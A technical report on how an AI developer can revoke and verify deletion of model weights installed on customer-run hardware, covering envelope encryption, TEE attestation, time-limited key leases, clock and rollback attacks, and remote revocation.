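# Withdrawing AI model weights from hardware the developer does not control, and verifying their deletion

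## What withdrawing a copy of the weights involves

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The largest models of 2025 had from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, even without the consent of the company that trained it. Companies that sell closed models, whose weights they do not publish, therefore tend to keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Some customers cannot send their data out, for instance because the law or their own rules require patient records or government files to stay in their own buildings. For these customers, the developer has to install the model where the data is.

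The developer is the company that owns the weights, the operator is the partner or customer that runs the hardware, and a site is one operator's installation. Withdrawing a copy of the weights means ending the operator's ability to run the model and, as far as possible, destroying every copy that the installation created. A lessor who collects a rented machine knows that the lessee no longer has it, but an operator can delete one copy of a file and keep an identical one, and copying leaves no mark on the original. The hard part of withdrawal is therefore showing afterwards that no usable copy survives.

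In 2026, Google's Gemini is the case best documented by a developer's own pages. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes software that runs Gemini models on the customer's own hardware and local network, in configurations Google has certified. (GDC is Google Distributed Cloud, the version of Google's cloud that runs in other people's buildings.) Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection, which it uses to keep checking the state of the protected machines that hold the model. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* calls the hardware "Google-managed", so the servers are in the customer's building but Google helps manage how they run. Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the supported models, and NVIDIA, whose chips the product uses, reported in May 2026 that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on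 Dell servers. Google Cloud also offers an air-gapped version of GDC, which has no outside connection.

### What lies on the operator's machines

The hardware maker and the key broker stand between the developer and the operator. The hardware maker builds processors with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates running code and data from the machine's owner and administrators. The key broker is the service that decides whether a machine may have the key to the weights. NVIDIA's reference architecture for proprietary models on self-hosted virtual machines, last updated in June 2026, includes all four parties. Its basic unit is the confidential virtual machine (CVM), a complete virtual computer that runs inside a TEE. The physical host can start and stop the CVM but cannot read its memory.

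A working site holds the weights in several forms at once. Plaintext means the weights in usable form, ciphertext the same weights encrypted.

| What lies at the site | Where | What a holder needs to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weight files | Disks, the virtual machine's image, backups | The data key |
| Data key in wrapped (encrypted) form | Beside the files or in a key store | The wrapping key, and the encrypted files |
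| Data key in plaintext | TEE memory, once the broker has released it | The encrypted files |
| Plaintext weights | CPU and GPU memory while the model serves requests | Only hardware |
| Temporary files and converted copies | The virtual machine's own storage | The key to that storage, if the software encrypts it |
| Snapshots and backups | The operator's storage | Depends on what they captured |

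Most of the difficulty is in the lower rows. Serving software often converts weights to another number format or splits them across GPUs, which makes a new copy each time. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* allows plaintext onto storage inside the virtual machine only when policy permits it and the storage is encrypted. Temporary readable files must stay inside the protected guest, which deletes them at shutdown. This is a design rule, and it holds only if the shutdown runs as planned, which it does not in a power cut. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* also puts inside the boundary anything that can reach intermediate results, such as the KV cache, which stores partial computations on the prompts. The KV cache holds customers' data but is not a copy of the weights.

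A model's size affects how many machines hold its plaintext weights. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a validated server with eight GPUs and about 760 GiB of GPU memory in total. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 930 GiB, so its plaintext weights would be spread over more than one such server.

### Two layers of keys

Developers commonly protect weight files with envelope encryption. The developer generates a data key *K* and encrypts the weights *W* with it to get the ciphertext *C* = Enc(*K*, *W*). It then encrypts *K* with a wrapping key *M* to get the wrapped key *L* = Enc(*M*, *K*). Anyone may store *C* and *L*. To recover the weights, a machine unwraps *K* from *L* with *M*, then decrypts *C* with *K*.

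With the second layer, replacing *M* means re-encrypting only the few dozen bytes of *K*, not the hundreds of gigabytes of weights. *M* is also small enough to keep inside a key management system (KMS), a service or device that uses keys on request and is built never to reveal them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that reading the weights then requires authorization under the KMS's policy rather than knowledge of a key. This helps withdrawal a great deal, because a developer can cancel an authorization but cannot make a machine it does not control delete a key.

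This benefit applies only to *M*. The KMS has to unwrap *K* and send it to the machine that will run the model, which then has *K* too. A usable copy of the weights can therefore take three forms: *W* itself; *C* with *K*; or *C* and *L* with the ability to have *M* applied to *L*. Changing a policy at the KMS disables only the third.

### How the key reaches the weights

The broker cannot see the machine, so before it releases a key it requires an attestation report as proof of what is running there. The report is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the code started in a TEE. It contains measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of that code, so changing one byte of the software produces a hash that no longer matches. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes these steps.

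1. The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's image, encrypts the weights, writes the release policy, and loads keys and policy into a KMS on the customer's premises.
2. The operator configures the firmware, host system and GPUs, and launches the virtual machine from the developer's image.
3. A verifier, the service that checks hardware evidence, issues a fresh nonce, a random number for one use.
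4. Software inside the virtual machine gathers evidence from the CPU and the GPU, together with the measurements, and binds all of it to the nonce. An attacker who recorded an earlier answer cannot replay it.
5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values. It rejects stale evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features and unapproved GPU states.
6. The key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier found, and sends the key into the virtual machine over a secure channel.
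7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to take requests.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) shows more clearly how the channel in step 6 keeps the operator out. It is a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with a prototype on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The software in the TEE creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key and puts the public key into the data in its attestation token. The broker encrypts its answer so that only the holder of the private key can open it, and an operator who copies the traffic gets nothing useful. In the prototype, the broker and the KMS behind it apply separate policies, and either can block the release.

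A cloud provider that runs the verifier for its own machines is vouching for itself. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced that customers of one Google Cloud service could now have Intel run the verifier instead. This shifts trust to Intel, which customers already had to trust to a large extent, because the signature on an Intel processor's report is only as reliable as Intel's protection of its signing keys.

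According to Bartock and colleagues, the measurements describe the virtual machine's initial state (firmware, bootloader, operating system and application code), so they do not cover what happens after it starts. Once the broker has released the key, the weights sit decrypted in memory, and a later change of policy takes effect only when a machine next requests the key. This is the reason for leases, which permit use of a key until a stated time.

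The location of the KMS determines how directly a developer can refuse that next request. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations. A KMS in the developer's account with the cloud provider that hosts the model is convenient, but an attacker who takes over the account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights. A KMS on the developer's own machine removes that risk, but the developer must build and connect it securely. A KMS inside the TEE keeps the key within the protected boundary, and for the most dangerous models the two companies read the security standards of RAND, an American research institute, as effectively requiring this option.

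That last choice makes withdrawal harder. If the key never leaves the site's TEE, the developer has no outside service it can tell to stop releasing the key, and must rely on the code inside the TEE to discard it. NVIDIA's on-premises KMS has a milder version of the same problem. In its reference implementation, the developer controls the policy for the model's key while the customer controls the infrastructure and its availability, so the developer's instruction has to reach a service on the operator's premises.

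### Who is trusted with what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven roles. The five relevant to withdrawal are listed below, using this report's names for the developer and operator.

| Role | Controls | Relied on for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, contents of the virtual machine's image, encryption, release policy | Defining the approved software and protecting the model | Access to the customer's infrastructure, data stores or operational logs |
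| Data owner | Rules for data, users and retention | Deciding what data may enter and what the logs may keep | Plaintext weights, keys, model internals |
| Operator | Host, firmware, launch environment, network, storage, monitoring | Availability and correct launch | Plaintext weights, keys, decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools, GPU set-up | Correct implementation and patching | Production keys, unless it runs the key-release service |
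| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier and release policy, KMS configuration | Correct enforcement and audit | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

One customer can be both data owner and operator. The hardware makers have no row, although every other row depends on them.

NVIDIA denies the developer access to the site's infrastructure and logs, and a customer with confidential data would be unlikely to accept a weaker restriction. This becomes a problem when the developer wants the weights back, because it cannot inspect the disks. Without the operator's help, it can see only which machines requested the key, what evidence they sent, and how the broker responded.

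NVIDIA says the design protects against a host administrator who reads guest memory, an attacker who pulls plaintext weights off a disk, theft of keys from ordinary secret stores, and standard debugging tools. It does not protect against a malicious image from the developer, vulnerable inference code inside the virtual machine, an application that logs the customers' data, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like) or physical attack on the chips. It also does not prevent denial of service, since the operator can switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch it.

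Two of these exclusions, the malicious image and the logging, threaten the customer's data. Most of the others could let weights leave the TEE, or a key reach the wrong machine, while every attestation report still looks valid. Perhaps the most ordinary of them is a flaw in the approved inference code, which the measurement doesn't detect because it only confirms that this code started. Another exclusion is the operator's control over availability. While the model is in service, blocking the network interrupts the operator's own service and reveals no secrets, but during a withdrawal it also prevents the developer's order to stop from arriving.

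### Three occasions for withdrawal

The simplest case is the end of a contract, when both sides know the date long in advance and the operator has promised in writing to stop using the model. But the operator also owns expensive hardware with a working copy on it, and could keep using the model without paying the developer. Most operators will presumably comply, but the developer still needs a method that works when an operator agrees to delete the weights and secretly keeps a copy. If the contract ends in a dispute, the developer can lose both the operator's cooperation and the notice period.

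When a developer retires a model, the operator usually remains a customer and will soon receive the successor. The developer has plenty of time and can move sites over one by one. If the operator resists, it does so for the practical reason that it has built and tested its applications on the old version. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* treats the change as a rotation, in which a new key replaces the old one.

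When a compromise is suspected, the developer has hours or less to act. The operator may be the victim, unaware that anything has happened, or the suspect, and the developer often cannot tell which. The intruder may also have got in through the developer's own systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator account of a developer on Amazon's cloud, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them and grants itself permission to decrypt with one policy edit. The log of key releases is the first thing to check, because the developer can use it to tell whether the thief has the weights or only ciphertext. The two companies recommend logging every use of the key management service for this purpose and, for particularly risky models, keeping the service offline except when a machine has to load the weights.

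NVIDIA's list of controls includes an "emergency disablement" that stops key release for approved or suspect workloads, with a documented authority, an audit record and a recovery procedure. The list also covers firmware updates, new images, key rotation and changes to the broker. None of the controls requires proof that old files or memory contents are gone.

### Four claims

A developer that reports withdrawing a copy may mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest. Each requires the ones before it.

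*No new start is possible.* No machine at the site can get the data key by requesting it, so a server that boots or restarts cannot decrypt the weights. The developer can establish this largely from its own side, by having the broker refuse requests. In one of NVIDIA's acceptance tests, the developer disables the key and decryption should fail at startup. The testers keep the denial record, the key's identifier, the policy version and the startup error. These are expected results for installers to check, and NVIDIA gives no figures on how installations have performed. The test does not affect a server that already has the key and never restarts.

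*Running copies have stopped.* Every virtual machine that received the key has shut down. Evidence for this has to come from the site, because the developer can directly observe only that the machines don't respond, and a running server with its network cable unplugged doesn't respond either.

*Known copies are erased.* This claim means that someone has made the data unrecoverable for every item on a list (encrypted files, released keys, memory contents, temporary files, backups). It doesn't cover copies missing from the list, so an operator can prove every listed erasure and still hold an unrecorded snapshot.

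Withdrawal requires that no usable copy survive outside the developer's own custody. Nobody else can hold the plaintext weights, the ciphertext together with the data key, or the ciphertext and the wrapped key with a way to get it unwrapped. This includes copies in storage the developer has never heard of, so inspecting a site can't show that the requirement is met. The only promising approach is to show that plaintext and data keys never left a small set of places and that none of those places still holds them. Stray ciphertext does little to weaken this argument, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the encrypted files to sit in ordinary cloud storage. Stray plaintext would defeat it, and their design covers the weights only while the model is running. They leave backups out of its scope and warn that an insecure backup may defeat the confidentiality of the model.

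## Keys that expire

Leases are common in distributed software. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a lease as a contract between a granter, who controls a resource, and a holder, who may use it for a fixed term without asking again and usually has to renew the lease when the term ends. For model weights, the granter is the developer's key broker, the resource is the data key, and the holder is the confidential virtual machine at the operator's site.

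Leases suit withdrawal because a machine stops when its lease expires, without needing an order to stop. An operator who cuts the network to block such an order also blocks the next renewal.

### How a lease works

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key release process that ends once the model is running in protected memory. A lease adds a deadline to the key, which must then be renewed repeatedly for as long as the model runs.

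1. The virtual machine sends the broker its attestation report, as for any key release, and notes what its own clock reads at that moment.
2. If the report passes, the broker records a lease number, the machine's identity and the length of the lease, say 24 hours.
3. The broker encrypts the data key and the lease terms together, so that only this machine can open them and the operator cannot remove the deadline.
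4. The machine decrypts the weights and serves requests, while a timer in the same measured code compares the clock with the deadline.
5. Well before the deadline, the machine sends a new report and asks for more time. It already has the key, so the broker answers only with a new deadline, signed and tied to the nonce in that report.
6. If no valid answer comes, the machine keeps trying until the deadline. Then it refuses further requests, overwrites the data key and the decrypted weights, and shuts down.

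The last step has to erase the decrypted weights as well as the data key. The machine needs the key only while it loads the model, so code that wiped the key but kept the decrypted weights could still answer requests.

The machine counts its lease term from when it sent the request, because the operator carries the messages and could delay the answer. If the term began when the answer arrived, an operator could hold the answer back for five hours and gain five hours of use. Trach and colleagues require that the holder's lease lie entirely within the granter's, so the machine stops before the broker's record shows the lease as over.

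*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) describes a working version for programs in enclaves, which are TEEs that protect a single program. Its leases last seconds. The supporting software checks the lease at least once a second and whenever the program resumes after an interruption. A thread that requests the time after the deadline must wait for an extension, and if the lease server has meanwhile given the lease to another instance, the software terminates the enclave. Because only one instance can hold a given lease at a time, a developer using a rule like this could treat the list of active leases as a list of running copies, which would help when withdrawing the weights.

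Similar proposals exist for other resources. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests time-limited licences for AI chips, which an authority could in effect revoke by refusing to renew them. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes leases for adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model.

### The code enforces the deadline

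The key itself does not expire. It is a string of random bits that will still decrypt the weights in ten years. The lease works because the broker sends the key only to software whose measurement it recognises, and because the developer has made sure that this software stops when the lease ends.

A lease therefore has no effect on a key that has left the TEE. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the inference code to copy out the data key can decrypt the weight files at any time. Adding leases to an existing site also puts no deadline on keys the broker has already released to older images that had no timer.

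The timer's code also has to be running to enforce the deadline. If an operator pauses the virtual machine an hour before the deadline, the timer stops too, and the key and the weights stay in encrypted memory throughout the pause. The operator can do little with them during that time, because a paused machine answers no requests and the host can't read its memory. But the developer can't tell a paused machine from one that has wiped itself. When the machine resumes, it has to check the clock before doing anything else.

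Trach and colleagues address a smaller version of this problem, in which a program checks its lease, finds it valid, and is interrupted before it sends its result, so the result goes out after the deadline. Their system puts the check and the sending into one hardware transaction on Intel processors, which the processor cancels if an interruption occurs between the two. A developer who is withdrawing a model can probably tolerate one late answer, provided the code checks the lease again before the next request.

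### How long use can continue

Suppose the developer decides to withdraw the weights and the broker refuses every renewal from that moment on. In the worst case the machine renewed just before the decision and has a full term ahead of it. Its clock may also run slow, and it needs some time to stop once the deadline has passed. The longest further use *U* is therefore

*U* ≤ *L* + *e* + *s*

where *L* is the length of the lease, *e* is the time that clock error adds to the term, and *s* is the shutdown time. Any delay between the decision and the change of policy at the broker comes on top.

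Suppose a machine has a 24-hour lease that it renews every 6 hours. It renews at noon on Monday, and the developer decides to withdraw the weights at 12:01. The broker refuses the renewal at 18:00 and every later one, but the machine runs until noon on Tuesday, nearly 24 hours after the decision. If the developer had decided at 17:59, the machine would still have stopped at noon on Tuesday, about 18 hours later. The code could stop the machine as soon as it receives an explicit refusal, which is a form of revocation before expiry, but an operator could still get the full day by blocking the message.

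A site can tolerate a broker outage of 18 to 24 hours, depending on when the broker fails. The machine has 24 hours left on its key if the broker goes down just after a renewal, and 18 hours if it goes down just before one. This assumes that the machine retries every few minutes after a failed renewal instead of waiting for the next 6-hour mark.

| Lease | Renewal every | Longest further use, before clock error and shutdown | Broker outage a running machine tolerates | Renewals per machine per day |
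|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 to 7 days | 1 |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 4 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 to 60 minutes | 96 |
| 1 minute | 15 seconds | 1 minute | 45 to 60 seconds | 5,760 |

A shorter lease gives the developer more control but makes the service more fragile. With a one-hour lease, a broker failure of just over an hour shuts down every site the broker serves, including hospitals and government offices that have done nothing wrong. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how large a licence for AI chips should be for the same reason, since smaller limits mean more frequent renewals.

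The renewal interval is easier to change because it does not affect the limit on further use. A machine with a 24-hour lease that renews every hour tolerates at least 23 hours of outage, and the developer's worst case is still 24 hours of further use.

Lease length matters most when withdrawal is unplanned. If a contract or a planned retirement has a known end date, the broker can issue final leases that end on that date, and the weights then stay usable past it only for the clock error plus the time needed to shut down. A suspected theft comes without notice, so the weights can stay usable for the rest of the current lease. A developer that worries mainly about theft would want leases of an hour or less, and would then have to run a broker that almost never fails. Disconnected sites cannot renew over a network, though *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that chip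 licences could also be delivered on physical media.

### Clocks the operator can reach

The clock error *e* is the part of the bound that an operator can try to enlarge. On most machines the owner controls the clock, and a lease expires on time only if the clock that measures it is accurate.

Processors count time in a register called the Time Stamp Counter (TSC), which goes up at a fixed rate. According to Trach and colleagues, a hostile operating system can interrupt the protected program, set the counter back, and let the program continue as if no time had passed. If the program runs in a virtual machine, the host can also apply a multiplier that slows the counter down. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip on the motherboard, has a clock that the operating system can't set directly. But the program has to request readings through the operating system, which can delay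 the answer until after the deadline. A signed reading also takes 50 to 600 milliseconds.

Trach and colleagues worked around this on Intel's SGX enclaves, where the host can alter the counter only while the enclave is interrupted. Their software detects each interruption, then checks the counter and compares its speed with a sequence of instructions whose duration the attacker can't control. If the speed is outside the expected range, the program aborts.

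Newer TEEs that protect whole virtual machines have part of the solution built in. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel TDX gives each protected machine a virtualised counter that code inside the machine cannot change. If the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) shifts the counter during a pause, the processor detects this and raises an error when the machine tries to resume. SecureTSC, a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP, keeps the protected machine's counter rising at a steady rate, unaffected by changes made by the hypervisor or other guests. A broker that relies on SecureTSC should confirm that it is on before granting a lease. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025) describes both protections similarly and adds that researchers are still exploring the attack surface of these larger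 TEEs.

A running machine can use a counter of this kind to time its lease without knowing the date. It records the counter's value when it sends its renewal request and stops when the counter has advanced by 24 hours' worth of ticks. Bettinger and colleagues give 15 microseconds per second as the standard tolerance for clock drift, which allows an error of about 1.3 seconds over 24 hours.

The error is much larger when an attacker controls the speed of the clock. The same paper reports that an attacker can misconfigure a TPM so that it drifts by up to 32.5% from real time. A clock that runs 32.5% slow takes about 35.6 real hours to count 24, which adds 11.6 hours to a 24-hour lease. So *e* hardly matters if the clock is sound, but it may be about half as long as the lease if the operator can influence the clock.

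After a restart the machine no longer has a usable count and may need the actual date, which it can get from a remote time server. In the usual protocol the machine records when it sent its request (*T*₁) and when the answer arrived (*T*₄), and the server adds when it received the request (*T*₂) and when it replied (*T*₃). The machine then estimates how far its clock is behind the server's as

θ = ((*T*₂ − *T*₁) + (*T*₃ − *T*₄)) / 2

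The formula is correct only if both messages took equally long. If the operator delays only the reply by two hours, θ comes out one hour too low, and the machine sets its clock an hour slow. Signing the messages doesn't prevent this, because the operator changes nothing in them. The machine can limit the error to half a second by discarding every exchange that takes longer than a second. This works only if the operator can't slow the machine's own counter, which it uses to time the round trip.

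In Triad, an earlier protocol for SGX, a group of enclaves kept a shared notion of time, and each measured the speed of its counter over short exchanges with a time server. An attacker who delayed some of those messages could distort the measured speed on one machine. Every enclave adopted the fastest clock in the group, so one fast clock could push the others arbitrarily far into the future. A fast clock ends leases early and interrupts the operator's service, but the danger for the developer is a slow clock, which lets leases run too long.

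TriHaRd, by Bettinger and colleagues, measures the counter's speed over a longer period, for example 100 seconds, corrects the clock only in small steps, and lets the enclaves check one another's clocks without copying them. It accepts a deviation of at most 960 microseconds when it checks against the time server every 64 seconds. The design withstands attackers who control the operating systems of fewer than half the machines. That assumption is doubtful at an operator's site, where one party runs all of them. A developer would have to place most of the machines elsewhere, or rely on the counters in TDX and SEV-SNP.

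A lease on weights could instead limit the amount of use, for example to ten million requests. The chip licences that O'Gara and colleagues discuss similarly permit a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until it gets a new licence. Such a lease would need no clock, but an operator could save the allowance and use it long after the contract had ended. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting real-time clocks in chips partly to prevent such stockpiling, but they warn that an attacker might slow a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with the power supply.

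### Restoring a saved state

Even a perfect clock doesn't help if the machine loses its record that the lease has ended. TEEs can save data to the operator's disk sealed, meaning encrypted under a key that only the approved software can obtain. According to *MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026), sealing keeps the data secret and detects changes to it, but does not show whether the data is the latest version. *Chimera* (2026) finds that, in both enclaves and protected virtual machines, whoever controls the operating system can give the TEE an old file and the TEE will accept it.

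Suppose the developer wants the machines to resume serving after a reboot even if the broker is down, so its code seals the data key and the lease record to disk. On Monday, with 20 hours left on the lease, the operator copies the disk. On Tuesday the lease ends, and the code deletes the sealed file. The operator restores Monday's copy and restarts the machine. The file is authentic and its lease record shows 20 hours remaining, so the machine starts serving again. The operator can repeat this every day.

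This rollback works because the record stores the time remaining on the lease. If it stored an end date, the restored file would show that the lease ended on Tuesday, and a machine that could get the true date from a trusted source would not start. Even with an end date, a rollback would return a saved request allowance to its earlier level and erase the record of an early revocation.

A **monotonic counter** is a hardware counter that can only go up and keeps its value when power is lost. Each time the software saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value with the state. At the next start, it checks whether the stored value is lower than the counter, which means the file is old. O'Gara and colleagues describe the same principle for chip licences, where each licence has a higher number than the one before and the chip rejects any licence with a lower number than the last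 one it used.

They also point out that flash memory wears out if the chip updates it too often, and that an attacker may cut the power during an update. For counts that change rarely, they suggest burning a tiny fuse for each step, which no one can reverse. Lease renewals would be rare enough, since a machine that renews four times a day makes about 1,460 renewals a year.

Current confidential virtual machines have no such counter, so anyone protecting such a machine has to keep the count somewhere else. Sommer, Misono and colleagues (2026) note in *CVM-Store* that SGX enclaves could use one, but each update took 60 to 250 milliseconds and the counter wore out within days under a heavy load.

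**Hash chains.** Memoir, an early system by Parno and colleagues, stored a single hash in a TPM in place of a counter. Kirschte and colleagues describe the technique and adapt it. The software keeps a running hash *h* of everything it has processed, and for each new input *d* it computes

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *d*ₙ)

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. The latest value goes into the TPM and also into the sealed file. When the software starts, it reads the file and checks that the two hashes match. Because each hash depends on the whole history, an old file can't match.

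Kirschte and colleagues write the new hash to the TPM before the computation starts. They criticise ElephantDP, which updated its counter only after the computation, because an operator could let a computation run, kill the program before it saved anything, and repeat this without limit. A lease that allows a fixed number of requests has the same weakness if the code deducts each request after answering it. Writing the hash first creates a risk for honest operators, since a crash midway leaves the TPM one step ahead of the file. Kirschte and colleagues solve this by also sealing the input. After a crash, the software can repeat the step only with that input, because no other input produces the hash in the TPM.

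The analysis assumes that an attacker can use the TPM only through its normal interface. An operator with the chip on its own premises may be able to access it in other ways.

**Counts kept elsewhere.** ROTE, another early design for SGX, replicated its counters across several machines so that an attacker who reset one could not erase the count. Like TriHaRd, it is less convincing where one operator runs every machine and might restart them all with old data. For weights on an operator's premises, the developer is the natural party to keep the count.

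CVM-Store, which Sommer and colleagues built for AMD SEV-SNP, shows how that can work. It relies on an outside service that stores one number for each virtual machine. A "trusted party" runs the checks and hands out keys, a role the developer would take here.

1. The virtual machine attests and receives the disk key and the details of the counter service, encrypted to a public key that it created for this start. The matching private key disappears when the machine shuts down, so every restart repeats this step.
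2. The machine opens its disk and reads the number stored there. It then asks the counter service for the current number.
3. If the numbers match, the machine starts. A restored snapshot has a lower number, and the machine rejects it as stale.

The machine groups its writes into epochs. At the end of each epoch it writes the new state to a free area of the disk, sends the next number to the service, and only then makes the new state current. The service accepts a number only if it is higher than the one it has stored. After a crash, the operator can roll the machine back no further than the last completed epoch, so a lease system should complete an epoch at every renewal. In the faster of two modes, the machine may lose up to two epochs.

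Checking with the developer at every start adds almost nothing to the time needed to load a large model. Sommer and colleagues measured about 188 milliseconds for the whole attestation and read speeds of up to 13.3 GiB per second for large encrypted files. At that speed, a 930 GiB model would take about 70 seconds to load.

That result favours a simpler scheme for leases, in which the machine keeps the data key and the lease record only in protected memory. The machine must contact the broker after every restart, and an old disk image contains only ciphertext. The drawback is that the site can no longer restart its machines during a broker outage. The 18 to 24 hours in the example then apply only to machines that keep running, and a power cut in the first hour of the outage takes the model offline until the broker returns.

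Operators sometimes have good reasons to restore a backup, for instance after a disk failure, and they would lose the installation if the system rejected every old state. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) therefore proposes a framework in which authorised parties can roll a system back and leave an auditable record. In CVM-Store, the trusted party can permit a restoration by setting the service's number to match the old state.

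The counter service and the broker need protection from rollback too. If the key management service runs on the customer's premises, as in NVIDIA's reference implementation, and keeps its release policy in an ordinary database, an operator who restores last month's backup may also restore last month's permission to use the key. At least the record of ended leases has to be kept where the operator cannot alter it or roll it back.

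*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that Wilde and colleagues used about 750 lines of code to add trusted time, rollback protection and secure migration to enclaves, and that moving an enclave with up to 16 KB of state interrupted service for 0.7 seconds. A lease record and a key would fit in 16 KB, and the much larger weights can stay encrypted on disk, where rolling them back would not help the operator.

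### Which claims a lease supports

A lease is good evidence that the model cannot be started again. Every restart needs the broker, so once the broker refuses the site's requests, no machine can restart on its own. This holds only if the machines store no usable key on disk, or if a counter outside the operator's control protects what they store.

Expiring keys are more useful for showing that running copies have stopped, because the developer can infer this without any message from the site. If the broker's log shows that the last renewal was at noon on Monday and the lease is 24 hours, no machine should be serving the model by shortly after noon on Tuesday. The evidence consists of the log, the attestation reports, and the source code that matches the measurements, all of which an auditor could check without entering the building.

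The inference assumes that the key was only ever released to working code that enforces the lease, and that the operator can't slow or reset the clock. It also assumes that the TEE kept the key and the weights inside, which is the hardest assumption to make when the operator owns the hardware. CVM-Store leaves physical attacks and side channels out of its scope, and O'Gara and colleagues write that the physical security of today's TEEs is not designed for untrusted hardware operators. A lease therefore can't protect against a dishonest operator with a laboratory and a few months.

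A lease only partly supports the claim that known copies are erased. The code should have overwritten the key and the weights in memory, but the developer has no report that it did, and a paused machine may still hold both. The lease does not erase the encrypted files on the operator's disks or in its backups. It also cannot support the claim that no usable copy survives anywhere, because anyone who obtained the data key during the lease can still decrypt those files after it ends.

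## Cutting off a site remotely

A lease ends at a time the developer set in advance. To withdraw permission sooner, the developer can change the key broker's release policy, refuse to trust the site's hardware, or order the running machines to stop.

| Lever | Stops at once | Stops at the next check | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the site or its measurements from the release policy | New key releases | Running machines, when they try to renew a lease | Machines that have no lease and never restart |
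| Distrust a chip, firmware version or certificate | Nothing until the verifier has the new list, then new key releases to that hardware | Running machines on that hardware, at renewal | Machines with no lease, and forged reports from a chip nobody has reported |
| Send a signed stop command | Machines that receive it | Machines that collect their commands at intervals | Machines whose operator blocks the message, until their lease ends |

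None of the three affects a data key or plaintext weights that have already left the TEE.

### Removing a site from the release policy

The broker's policy includes a list of approved measurements. In NVIDIA's design for containers (packaged applications, here each in its own small protected virtual machine), a separate service supplies these reference values to the verifier. If the developer deletes a measurement, no machine at any site can get the key while running that image.

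Rejecting an image's measurement works for a faulty image, but it is too broad for removing one operator, because every operator who installs that image sends the same measurement. The broker could tell operators apart by issuing each one a credential, although an operator can lend a credential to someone else. A processor's identity is harder to pass on, since it comes from the certificate behind the signature on the attestation report. A developer that registers every site's processors in advance can cut off one site without affecting the others.

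NVIDIA's workflow also has a gap between attestation and the release of the key. A machine that passes attestation receives a token, which it presents to request the key. If the developer removes the site between these two steps, the machine still has a valid token. The broker therefore has to check the current policy when it receives the token, or issue tokens that expire within a few minutes.

A refusal to release keys takes effect at once only if the developer controls the service that releases them. If the service runs in the operator's building, the operator can block the policy change. One remedy is to give the on-site service its own lease, so that it stops releasing keys unless the developer keeps renewing its permission.

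### Distrusting the hardware

A processor signs its attestation reports with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The verifier follows the chain of certificates from that key up to the manufacturer's root certificate, which it already trusts. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a single chip whose key has leaked, or revoke an intermediate certificate, which invalidates the certificates of every chip under it. When researchers find a flaw in a firmware version, the manufacturer can mark that version as out of date, and verifiers can then refuse reports from machines that still run it.

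A verifier that stores a copy of the revocation list keeps accepting a newly revoked chip until it updates that copy, and an operator who runs the verifier on its own premises could block the update. The verifier should therefore reject all reports once its list is too old. NVIDIA's container design avoids part of the problem by sending evidence from the specialised hardware to outside services, such as NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or Intel Trust Authority, where the operator can't block an updated list.

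Revoking a firmware version affects every site that uses it, even those with no connection to the incident. Honest operators can install the new firmware and request the key again. Until they do, the developer must either interrupt their service or leave the weights exposed to a known flaw. If a chip itself is revoked, the site has to replace it.

Manufacturers revoke hardware because it is no longer secure. When an operator's contract ends, its processors are still secure, and Intel or AMD would be unlikely to revoke them over a commercial dispute. But the developer can keep its own list of chips for the broker to refuse, without waiting for the manufacturer.

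Such lists cover only failures that someone has noticed. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can use a machine with no TEE to sign a report with any measurement and a fresh nonce, and the broker will send that machine the data key. The developer can revoke the chip later, but by then the data key is on a machine where no code enforces the lease.

### Ordering running machines to stop

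A stop command is a short signed message that tells the code in the TEE to overwrite the data key and the weights and shut down. The developer builds the public key for checking the signature into the virtual machine's image, so the operator can't replace it without changing the measurement. Each command names the lease it ends, so an outsider can't record a command and resend it to shut down a site the developer has since readmitted.

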